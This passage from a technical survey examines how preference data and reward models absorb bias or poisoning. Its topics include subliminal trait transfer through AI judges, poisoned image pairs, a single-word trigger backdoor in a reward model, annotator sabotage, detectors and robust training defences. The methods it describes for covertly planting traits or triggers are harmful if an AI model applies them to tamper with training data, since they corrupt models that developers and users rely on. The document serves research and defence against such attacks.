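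A plausible cause is that African American Language is rare in the preference datasets behind these models, as Mire and colleagues found. A reward model with few examples of the dialect would have to extrapolate from standard English, which could produce this result even if annotators didn't dislike the dialect.

### A liking for cats, passed on through numbers

When an AI judge supplies the labels, it may pass on traits that have nothing to do with the outputs it compares. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), using two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. One copy, the student, wrote five continuations of a list of numbers. The other, the judge, was told in its instructions that it loved a certain animal. The team then trained the student on the judge's choices and asked the student to name its favourite animal.

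The judge didn't state its choices in words. Instead, the team calculated how much its instructions changed the probability of each continuation:

score = log P(numbers | instructions to love cats) − log P(numbers | neutral instructions)

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen output and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected output. This formula helps explain why the method can work. Because the student and the judge are copies of the same model, the score has the same form as the reward implied by DPO, with the cat-loving copy in place of the tuned model. The labels therefore push the student towards writing the numbers that a cat-loving copy of itself would write. The formula doesn't imply that the student's answers about animals should also change, but the same parameters produce both those answers and the numbers.

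To measure the effect, the team trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The table shows how far apart the two students ended up in their preference for the target animal, apparently in percentage points of probability:

| Animal | DPO, first round | DPO, second round | Supervised, first round | Supervised, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.3 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
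| Lion | 13.2 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

These figures overstate the effect one biased judge would have, because reversing the labels pushes the second student the other way. Compared with a control, DPO on the original labels raised the preference for cats by 5.5 and for lions by 9.5, but for pandas by only 0.3. In the second round, the trained students wrote new numbers for the judge to score, and the effect grew with supervised fine-tuning, which used only the chosen outputs, but shrank with DPO.

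The judge in this setup picked both the best and the worst of five continuations, which allows 20 possible results, or about 4.3 bits of information. Magistrali and colleagues therefore understate the judge's control when they describe the labels as carrying one bit per comparison. Most AI judges, by contrast, only label two outputs that someone else has selected.

The team also tried that more realistic arrangement, in which the student wrote two continuations and the judge picked one. They then compared the two students on 50 versions of the question about animals and counted how often the student trained on the original labels gave the target animal a higher probability. If the labels had no effect, the rate should be about 50%. It was 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the effect was in the wrong direction. A judge that had the instructions and was also fine-tuned to like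 the animal did better for lions (84%) and pandas (62%), but not for cats (2%).

The evidence for a hidden channel is much stronger when someone can read the judge's internal probabilities than when they see only its answers. The main results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and the team chose animals the judge already somewhat favored. A preference for lions is harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether safety training would resist a more dangerous trait.

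### Scores instead of choices

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied a judge that scores outputs one at a time. The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each student's judge was a copy of its base model that the team had instructed or fine-tuned to like one animal. The student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and each list's score was how probable it was according to the judge. The team then tuned the student on these scores with GRPO.

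This is a harder test than the one by Magistrali and colleagues, who isolated the trait's effect by subtracting a neutral judge's score. Kim and Choi left in what judges have in common, which made up at least 96% of the judges' effect in their design. To measure the rest, they trained a second student with a judge that favored a different animal and compared the two students.

The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two produced too few valid lists to use. Of the other 46, 17 showed a reliable shift in the judge's direction, according to a test that should keep false positives to about 5% of the findings. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7% between the two students, and the largest reliable one by about 18%. The students' actual answers rarely changed.

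There is good evidence that the judges' preferences caused the shift. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The students changed as much overall as before, but the shift towards the judge's animal disappeared.

The lists also contained traces of the trait that a person would not notice. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with the name of their animal, and the instructions made a judge favour either larger or smaller numbers. Judges built on a different family of models, or on larger models, also had such preferences, but they favoured different lists, and the team detected no transfer to the students. A developer whose judge and generator come from different families may therefore face less risk of this kind of transfer.

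Another method depends less on matching models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes work by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who selected pairs from an existing preference dataset by scoring how much a hidden instruction raised a language model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. The selected pairs looked unrelated to the instruction, but DPO on them produced the behaviour it described, even in different student models. The effect may have transferred between models because ordinary answers, compared with lists of numbers, contain more cues that different models treat alike.

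An attacker could use this kind of selection when publishing a "cleaned" version of an open dataset. The attacker wouldn't have to flip any labels or add any pairs, so checking every label would find nothing wrong.

Neither Magistrali and colleagues nor Kim and Choi showed that demographic bias can pass through a judge in this way. The nearest test used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Kim and Choi found a reliable shift at the end of training in six of 12 combinations, but two of those shifts went against the judge's preference. Where the students' implied choices about their own manner moved with the judge's preference, they moved by at most one percentage point.

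A prejudiced judge usually wouldn't need a hidden channel. If the outputs show or mention people, it can openly favor one group in its labels. The hidden channel would matter most to a developer who had removed every pair that mentions a group and assumed the judge's other labels were safe.

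## Can poisoned or biased preference data be detected?

Developers can often detect a bias they already suspect, but current methods are poor at finding one that nobody has thought of. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors on BadReward's altered images, and each found less than 7% of the poisoned pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. Directly testing whether the reward model preferred bald CEOs would have exposed one of those attacks, but a developer would have needed a reason to test for baldness. Broad skews are easier to find because they affect thousands of pairs.

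### Looking for unusual pairs

The simplest detectors assume that poisoned pairs look different from clean ones. One option is to measure how far an image's features lie from the average. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for features that vary together:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the image's feature vector, m is the average vector, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose sharpness and contrast both have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image that scores 2 on both has a distance of about 2.1, while an image with a sharpness of 2 and a contrast of −2 has a distance of about 8.9 because that combination is rare.

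An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features until each item is separated from the rest, which usually takes fewer splits for unusual items. A reward z-score is the number of standard deviations between a reward score and the average. BadReward's altered images have the features of something the prompt didn't ask for, so a clean reward model should give them low scores.

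Duan and colleagues applied the first two methods to the chosen image's features and to the difference between the two images' features. They applied z-scores to the chosen image's score and to the reward gap. In the table, AUC is the chance that a random poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector examined | Method | AUC | Poison found at 1% false positives | Poison found at 5% false positives |
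|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Chosen image | isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between images | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between images | isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Chosen image's score | z-score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward gap | z-score | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Even the best detector may have succeeded partly by recognising the image generator rather than the poisoning, because the poisoned images came from different generators than most of the clean ones. The isolation forests did worse than guessing, which means the poisoned images looked more ordinary than the clean ones. Feature collision could explain this, because the features it imitates, such as those of a bald man, aren't unusual in themselves.

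The test also made detection easier than it may be in practice, because Duan and colleagues set the thresholds on pairs they knew were clean and trained the reward model used for the z-scores on clean data. A developer with a suspect dataset may have no clean part to use.

When few pairs are poisoned, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even at a low false-positive rate. Suppose a dataset has 45,000 pairs, of which 900 are poisoned. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best detector finds about 58 poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 441 clean ones, so roughly one flag in nine is correct. At 5%, it finds 214 and wrongly flags 2,205, so about one in eleven is correct. Because there are 49 clean pairs for every poisoned one, the detection rate would have to be 49 times the false-positive rate for half the flags to be correct.

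Deleting all the flagged pairs wouldn't help much either. At the 5% setting, it would lower the poison ratio from 2% to about 1.6%. When Duan and colleagues wrote the labels themselves to make a reward model favour strawberries in pictures of fruit, the reward offset was already at its highest with 1.5% poison.

Asking people to relabel the suspicious pairs fails for a different reason. Judging by the blind study described earlier, they would dispute about 29% of pairs whose preferred image openly shows the attacker's concept, but only 8% of the altered pairs. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner would also keep most of the altered ones, because the attacker deliberately makes the competing images worse.

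Annotators could also report images that look odd. In the same study, three people checked each pair. Individually, they flagged between 0.83% and 7.5% of the altered images, but combining their verdicts by vote left only 0.83% flagged, which discarded most of the warnings. Keeping every individual flag would cause false alarms, because individuals also flagged up to 5% of the unaltered images.

### Checking the annotators

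Checking an annotator's choices against other annotators' choices, or against questions with known answers, can miss someone who is dishonest about only one subject. If an HPDv2 contractor with the average workload of about 14,000 choices lied only on 45 pairs comparing two car brands, their overall agreement rate would change by at most 0.3 percentage points. That is less than the standard error from chance alone, which is about 0.4 points at a typical agreement rate of 70%.

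Checking each subject separately is much more sensitive. If people are evenly split between the brands, 45 choices in a row for the same one are almost impossible by chance. But a developer who doesn't know which subject to check must test many. Checking 57 contractors on 1,000 subjects takes 57,000 tests. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, the developer should flag only results less likely than about one in a million, such as 21 identical choices in a row. This rule would catch the lone contractor, but it would miss nine accounts that each made five of the false choices. It would also flag an honest fan of the brand.

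Consensus methods estimate the annotators' reliability and the correct labels together. They start with a majority vote, score each annotator against it, recount the votes with more weight for reliable annotators, and repeat. A common rule gives someone who is right with probability q a weight of

ln(q / (1 − q))

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and outvotes five who are right 60% of the time, whose combined weight is 2.03. An annotator who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side. With preferences, however, being "right" mostly means agreeing with the majority, so someone with unusual tastes can get a lower weight, as a saboteur would.

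Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, measured how much tastes differ in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices between chatbot answers that records who made each choice. They estimated a separate taste for each annotator:

P(A beats B) = σ(α + βₐ · z + γ · ℓ)

Here z measures how much more answer A shows some feature than answer B, ℓ is the difference in length, and βₐ is the annotator's taste for the feature. Annotators varied most in their preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Lists were much more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A consensus method could wrongly treat these people as unreliable whenever the format decided their choice.

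A fairer way to look for sabotage is to use the same model to measure how far each annotator's taste is from the average. If tastes follow a bell curve, those two figures imply an average taste for paragraphs of about −0.38. An annotator at +0.2 is 1.4 standard deviations from the average, which is an ordinary minority taste, while one at +3 is eight standard deviations away and deserves a closer look. This can't show an annotator's motive, and an attacker who follows the planted rule only some of the time would look much less extreme.

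### Describing what a dataset rewards

Movva and colleagues also developed a way to describe a dataset's preferences without deciding in advance what to look for. They turn each answer into a vector of features, subtract one answer's vector from the other's, and pass the result to a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rebuilds a vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

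Here x is the original vector and x̂ is the rebuilt one. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vector b to make the two as similar as possible. TopK keeps the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to stand for something a person can recognise. Movva and colleagues used a variant with 32 entries, with an average of four active.

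A language model then described each entry by comparing pairs in which that entry was strongly active, and another model checked the descriptions against other pairs. The team calculated how much each described feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length was held equal.

They ran this on seven preference datasets. In votes from LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they found there. The competing answer often contained unsafe material. The preference was the opposite in HH-RLHF, where complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

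In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators probably didn't dislike the subject, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant, and few auditors would have thought to test for that.

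The method is much better suited to detecting broad skews than narrow poisoning, because a preference that affects 0.1% of pairs is unlikely to get one of the 32 entries. The described features also captured only about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues compared this approach with their own, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the LMArena preference against refusals that the written principles missed.

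*UNMASK* (2026) searches for textual features that predict which answer was chosen. In the safety section of the RewardBench 2 test set, apologetic refusals had 161 times the odds of being chosen. This isn't necessarily a bias, since refusing is often the right answer in a safety test. It also found that answers with section headings tended to be chosen on factual questions, which is harder to justify.

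In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask a language model to suggest reasons for choosing each option and condense them into a few named dimensions that people can inspect and correct. The dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked its small classes, not its earlier place in the alphabet. But an attacker's labels might follow a rule as arbitrary as alphabetical order. A language model asked for sensible reasons wouldn't suggest such a rule, so this approach could easily miss poisoning.

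### Tracing errors to single labels

A reward model's errors can also lead a developer back to the labels that caused them. An influence function estimates how giving one training pair slightly more weight would change the loss on a separate validation set:

influence of pair i = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss and ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the training loss and determines how far the parameters move for a given gradient. A pair with positive influence increases the validation loss.

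In the doctors example, 80 clicks went to men and 20 to women. If a small set of trusted pairs splits evenly, each click on a man has an influence of +0.375 and each click on a woman has an influence of −1.5. The method correctly identifies the clicks on men as the ones pushing the model away from an even split. But if the trusted pairs had also split 80 to 20, every influence would be zero, so the choice of trusted pairs determines what counts as an error.

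In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to look for biased labels in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers and, in a second experiment, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. To detect the length bias, they used trusted pairs in which people had chosen a concise answer, and to detect the flattery bias, pairs in which people had chosen an unflattering one. Influence functions had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other detectors that rank pairs by a score, including Mahalanobis distance.

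An AUC of 0.80 doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful at a low false-positive rate. The best detector in the BadReward test had a similar AUC but missed nearly all the poison when its false-positive rate was held to 1%. A result from the original HH-RLHF labels, which nobody had flipped, is more encouraging. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. A developer with limited time for manual checks would therefore find more than three times as many errors by starting with the most suspicious labels than by checking labels at random.

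Fifty trusted pairs were enough for accurate detection, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took trusted pairs from another dataset, the AUC for detecting length bias fell to 0.62. Someone also had to suspect a bias toward length or flattery before choosing the pairs. Influence functions might even catch BadReward's altered images, because they depend on how a pair changes the reward model, not on what people can see in it. This is a guess, since Min and colleagues tested only text. The trusted pairs would also have to include images of bald and non-bald CEOs.

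The team also used influence values to compare a simulated ordinary annotator with a simulated expert. Both scored answers by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but with different weights. Adjusting the ordinary annotator's weights according to the influence values raised their agreement with the expert by 15.8%. This could help a developer see how an annotator's priorities differ before deciding whether to exclude that annotator. The simulation didn't allow for disagreement about how correct an answer is, which may occur among real annotators.

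### Looking inside the reward model

Sparse autoencoders can also break down a reward model's internal activity into features. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activity. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o rated these features' relevance to safety, and the team kept the 32 with the highest rating.

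They then scored every preference pair. For each answer, they added up the activity of the safe features, subtracted that of the unsafe ones, and divided by the answer's length. The pair's score was the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's. A very low score is a sign that annotators chose the less safe answer.

Retraining without the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety section:

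| Reward model | All pairs | Without a random 4% | Without the lowest-scoring 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.30% | 92.97% | 94.20% |
| 3 billion parameters | 94.86% | 94.32% | 96.46% |

The gains are modest. The safety section has 740 pairs, so the smaller model's lead over random removal is about nine correct answers, which could be chance. The larger model's lead is about 16 correct answers. Removing more pairs did not improve the results further.

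Stronger evidence that the scores identify influential pairs comes from using them to choose which labels to corrupt. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring 0.5% of pairs, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 83.1%, while flipping a random 0.5% did no damage. With 5% flipped, it fell to 71.8%, but accuracy on ordinary chat was slightly higher than before, so a developer who checked only chat would have missed the attack. The experiment didn't test whether the scores can find poison that someone else has planted.

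*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a detector for inputs that make a reward model reverse a correct ranking. One of its four reward models had learned a trigger from a dataset with a 10% poison ratio. Adding the trigger, a single meaningless word, reversed 92.5% of the rankings the model had got right on HH-RLHF. A small classifier distinguished these inputs from normal ones with 54.3% accuracy using the model's raw activations and 92.7% accuracy using sparse autoencoder features.

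However, the classifier was trained on examples containing the same trigger, so a developer would need to know the trigger in advance. The researchers tested unfamiliar changes only for two other ways of reversing a ranking, paraphrasing and attaching praise or warnings to the answers, both on a clean reward model. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases, and from 93.9% to 83.1% when the praise and warnings were unfamiliar. The method may be more useful for investigating a reversal that someone has already noticed, because it can point to the trigger word, though it doesn't identify the poisoned training pairs.

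*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model so that developers can inspect the features behind its scores. But even a clearly biased feature doesn't prove that the preference data is biased, because the bias may come from the language model the reward model was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in values between reward models to these base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

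### Testing for one attribute at a time

A developer can test a reward model for bias using only its scores on a counterfactual set, which contains matched pairs of images or texts that differ in one attribute. The developer checks whether the average reward gap between the two items in a pair is zero. If the average gap is a fifth of the standard deviation of the individual gaps, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

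A larger bias can be detected with far fewer pairs. For the prompt "CEO", Duan and colleagues' CLIP-based reward model preferred the bald man in 49.2% of test pairs when clean and 95.3% after the attack. These pairs weren't perfectly matched, but with an effect this large, testing just 20 pairs for this preference would probably have revealed the attack, even though the altered images were hard to spot in the dataset.

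Detection is difficult because developers may not know what to test for. A reward model that favours bald CEOs may treat bald teachers normally, so a developer has to find both the attribute (baldness) and the trigger ("CEO"). Testing 100 attributes with each of 10,000 words means testing a million combinations, and allowing two-word triggers raises that to ten billion. Auditors who test for gender and racial bias avoid this problem by choosing the attributes in advance, but their tests can't detect a preference for a brand or a hairstyle.

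Testing for known biases is still worthwhile because they persist. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong text reward models and found continuing problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. They also found two less familiar biases, related to the order of the answers and to writing styles typical of particular language models.

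*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find suitable tests automatically. It takes 50 preference pairs, proposes explanations for the reward model's scores, and keeps those that pass a two-way counterfactual test on pairs where the reward model disagrees with people. This removes the need for a preset list, but it can only find problems that appear in the sample. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including it.

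### Filtering the finished pictures

A developer can also screen the generator's output rather than the data or the reward model. Duan and colleagues ran two safety filters on 256 pictures from their poisoned generators for each of the six attacks. In the traffic accident attack, 62.11% of the pictures showed blood before filtering. The Q16 filter cut this to 3.91%, while the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker cut it only to 58.98%.

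Q16 rejected three-quarters of the traffic accident pictures, including 43 of the 97 without blood. Of the 64 pictures it let through, ten showed blood.

For the other five attacks, neither filter reduced how often the attacker's concept appeared by more than 2.73 percentage points. The filters are designed to catch unsafe pictures, and a picture of a bald CEO, a strawberry or a person with dark skin isn't unsafe. The problem is how often such pictures appear, which a filter can't measure by checking one picture at a time.

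Standard quality scores can also fail to reveal the change. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned generators' scores for matching the prompt and for general appeal stayed within 0.6% of their earlier values. Duan and colleagues also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a set of pictures with a reference set. It fell slightly on ordinary prompts, which normally indicates improvement, but rose by 18% to 21% on prompts containing the triggers.

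A developer might be able to use that difference to search for unknown biases, by comparing a generator's pictures before and after tuning, one subject at a time, and inspecting the subjects that changed most. This would require a wide range of prompts, but the developer wouldn't have to guess the attribute. Duan and colleagues already knew the triggers when they made their comparison, so they didn't test it as a detector. Tuning on clean data also changes pictures, so the developer would need a second generator tuned on trusted data to judge how much change is normal.

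## What reduces the damage, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce a bias they can identify, such as a preference for men or for attractive faces, with little measured drop in quality. Protection against a deliberate attacker is much weaker. In one experiment, a training loss designed to tolerate careless labelling removed three-quarters of the damage from random label flips, but it nearly quadrupled the damage when an attacker chose which labels to flip.

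### Losses that expect some labels to be wrong

A developer who believes that a share ε of the labels is wrong at random can correct the loss for it. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, describe a version for DPO that Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024. If z is the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice and ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) is the ordinary loss, the corrected loss is

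((1 − ε) · ℓ(z) − ε · ℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of random flips. In the doctors example, people clicked on the man in 80 of 100 pairs. If 30% of the 100 labels then flip at random, about 62 will favour the man, and the ordinary loss leads to a gap of 0.49 instead of 1.39. The corrected loss has the same effect as replacing the observed share p with (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 62% back into 80%.

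However, this formula moves every uneven split further from 50-50, whatever caused it. If people are evenly divided and an attacker flips 15 of the 100 labels in the man's favour, the ordinary loss produces a gap of 0.62. With ε = 0.3, the correction turns 65% into 87.5% and produces a gap of 1.95, so the defence roughly triples the attacker's effect.

Knowing the true share of false labels doesn't solve this. In the car example, the attacker's 45 flips are 0.1% of the dataset, and correcting for 0.1% moves the gap from 2.94 to 2.96. A bound on random noise relies on errors being spread evenly, but an attacker concentrates them on one subject. With BadReward's altered images, no label is false, so the correct ε is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary loss.

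Yang and colleagues compared several defences on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of the labels flipped. They chose which labels to flip in three ways: at random, by taking the pairs whose two answers differed most in their features, or by picking flips that steered training towards a target model. The table shows how far each trained model's probabilities for 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a model trained on clean data with ordinary DPO.

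| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the most different pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Random-noise loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty on parameter changes | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The first column flatters the random-noise loss and trimming, because the team told both methods that there was no attack.

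### Trimming the pairs an attacker could use most

Yang and colleagues designed a defence called trimming for chosen flips. As described earlier, each flip shifts the gradient of a log-linear generator by a fixed vector. The vector's length is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate that length without knowing whether anyone has tampered with the pair. Trimming deletes the K pairs with the longest vectors before training. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

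The method comes with a guarantee. Let N be the number of pairs and s₁, s₂, … the lengths of their vectors, from longest to shortest. If the attacker flips at most K labels, the average gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

(K · s₍K+1₎ + s₁ + … + s₍K₎) / N + K · s₍K+1₎ / (N − K)

The first term accounts for honest pairs that trimming removes, and the second accounts for flipped pairs that it leaves in. Dividing their sum by a measure of the loss's curvature gives a limit on how far the parameters can deviate. The limit holds for any choice of K flips, even if the attacker knows the defence. It assumes a log-linear generator and training that stays within a bounded region, and it fails if the developer sets K below the true number of flips.

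Suppose a dataset has 45,000 pairs and K is 900. If the 900 longest vectors average 1.2 and the next one has length 1, the trimming bound is 0.044 + 0.020 = 0.064. With ordinary DPO, the flips can't shift the average gradient by more than (s₁ + … + s₍K₎)/N, which is 0.024 here. The trimming bound contains that same sum plus other positive terms, so it is always larger. The guarantee therefore limits the damage but doesn't show that trimming works better than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues say it doesn't rank the methods.

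In the experiment, trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming deletes. Against targeted flips, it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and also removed many honest ones.

Trimming combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters cut the damage from targeted flips to 0.118, but the penalty alone cut it to 0.130. Much of that protection may come from the model learning less. The starting model was about 20.2 from the clean model in parameter distance, slightly closer than the model trained with trimming and the penalty, which was 21.2 away.

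The penalty also has a drawback when nobody attacks. On clean data it caused a divergence of 0.069, which is more than ordinary DPO showed when 30% of the labels were flipped at random. In smaller tests on three datasets, the penalised methods ended up at least twice as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did when a targeted attack changed 5% of the labels. They clearly helped when the attack changed 20% or 30% of the labels, but many of the attacks described earlier need less than 5%.

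Choosing K is difficult too. In another test with 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues found the best K for each run by comparing with a clean model, which a real developer wouldn't have. Without the penalty, the best choice in 16 of 18 runs was not to trim at all.

### Paying for labels where models disagree

Deleting suspicious pairs leaves most of BadReward's poison in place, as the detection tests showed. A developer could instead collect more human labels where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, look for such cases by training several preference models and measuring how much their predictions vary.

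One approach trains two language models to search for comparisons on which preference models disagree. The first writes an answer meant to keep the preference models in agreement, and the second writes an alternative meant to make them disagree. In small experiments with a simulated judge instead of people, this search produced more comparisons that both caused strong disagreement and reversed the judge's preference.

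Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the preference models may agree on a wrong answer. This is likely if they all learned from the same poisoned pairs. The method is better suited to finding subjects the dataset barely covers, and it adds the cost of several models and more annotation.

### Balancing the identities in text

A developer who knows which attribute causes a bias can add training pairs in which that attribute doesn't predict the label. Kumar and colleagues did this for prefixes such as "I am a woman". They made three copies of each pair of answers, added a randomly chosen prefix to each answer in the copies, and kept the original label.

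The random prefixes make any fixed bonus costly. Let h be the reward gap between the better and worse answers without prefixes, and b the bonus for "woman" over "man". In the copies with one of each, "woman" is on the better answer about half the time, so the average loss is

½ · [−log σ(h + b) − log σ(h − b)]

This is smallest when there is no bonus (b = 0), for any h. With h = 1, it is 0.31 at b = 0 and 0.41 at b = 1.

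Before augmentation, the reward model trained on legal questions chose its favoured prefix in an average of 94% of comparisons for gender and 87% for race. In both cases, prefixes changed its accuracy by about five percentage points on average. Charts from Kumar and colleagues show that, after augmentation, preferences between named groups were within one standard deviation of zero across the datasets, and prefixes changed accuracy much less. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed close to its earlier level.

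Training on race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training on gender prefixes did. So a developer may get some protection for attributes that were not included in the training.

The augmented models still markedly preferred answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise irrelevant information. But in the random copies, worse answers lacked a prefix as often as better ones did, so those copies don't explain the preference. The preference could still disadvantage answers that mention an identity.

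The main drawbacks are needing up to four times as many training pairs and assuming that a prefix never changes which answer is better. That assumption is reasonable for most legal questions, but it fails when someone asks to hear from people who have been pregnant.

### Changing the instructions or correcting the scores

For images, a developer can try to prevent the bias toward attractive faces while collecting labels. Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference only slightly shrinks the attractive faces' lead on the simulated leaderboard. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's annotators may have looked more carefully because they wrote descriptions and gave ratings first. In the face-ranking study, people who took longer tended to show less bias, though the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

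One proposal is to experiment with question wording, time limits and separate ratings for different qualities. Time limits and separate ratings would probably make each label more expensive. A question about fidelity also measures something different from what users like, so a developer who wants appealing pictures may lose information they need.

Switching to another reward model takes fewer resources, but it can replace one bias with another. HPSv2.1 lacks the strong preference for men that Cai and colleagues found in HPSv2.0, but it strongly rewards attractive faces.

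Mannering and colleagues also tried correcting the scores of finished reward models. They estimated each face's attractiveness A with a neural network and adjusted the score S:

Ŝ = S + b · A + c

The corrected score is Ŝ = S + bA + c, where S is the original score and A is the picture's attractiveness rating. The values of b and c are chosen to keep the new scores close to the old ones while reducing the mutual information between Ŝ and A, which is zero when knowing a picture's attractiveness doesn't help predict its score. Because c is added to every score, it doesn't change the gap between any two. Suppose b is −0.5, and two pictures score 2.0 and 1.8 with attractiveness ratings of 0.9 and 0.3. Leaving out c, their corrected scores are 1.55 and 1.65, so the less attractive face now ranks higher.

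The team fitted b and c on 1,000 pictures from each of five image generators and tested them on another 9,000 each. These are the correlations between attractiveness and score, averaged over the five generators:

| Reward model | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| HPSv3 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| MPS | 0.19 | 0.03 |

This correction takes little work because it leaves the reward model unchanged, but it can remove legitimate information. If good lighting makes faces look more attractive, the correction penalises good lighting. The loss of information should usually be small, because even a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only 11% of the variation in scores.

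The results show weaker correlations, but they don't show that a generator tuned with the corrected scores makes better pictures. Tuning could also exploit the attractiveness network's mistakes, leading the generator to produce attractive faces that the network rates as plain.

Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to affect the score only when the prompt asks for it. Their fixed correction would penalise attractive faces even when a user asked for them, so a developer would need to switch it off for such prompts.

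### Removing a direction from the features

Score correction needs a new estimate of the attribute for every picture. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, instead removes demographic information from the features that a CLIP-based reward model scores. The basic method for gender has four steps:

1. Label a set of pictures by perceived gender and compute their features ψ.
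2. Fit a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from a weighted sum of the features: P(man) = σ(w · ψ + a).
3. Scale the weight vector w to length 1 and call the result u. This is the direction that the probe uses to separate men from women.
4. Before computing any reward, replace ψ with ψ′ = ψ − (u · ψ)u, which removes the part of the features that lies along u.

Suppose the features have two dimensions and u is (0.6, 0.8). A picture of a man has features (2, 1), and a matching picture of a woman has (0.2, −1.4). Their components along u are 2 and −1. Subtracting those components leaves both pictures with features (0.8, −0.6). If the reward is the first feature plus half the second, the man's picture scores 2.5 and the woman's −0.5 before the projection, and both score 0.5 afterwards. Race is represented by several directions, which the developer removes together.

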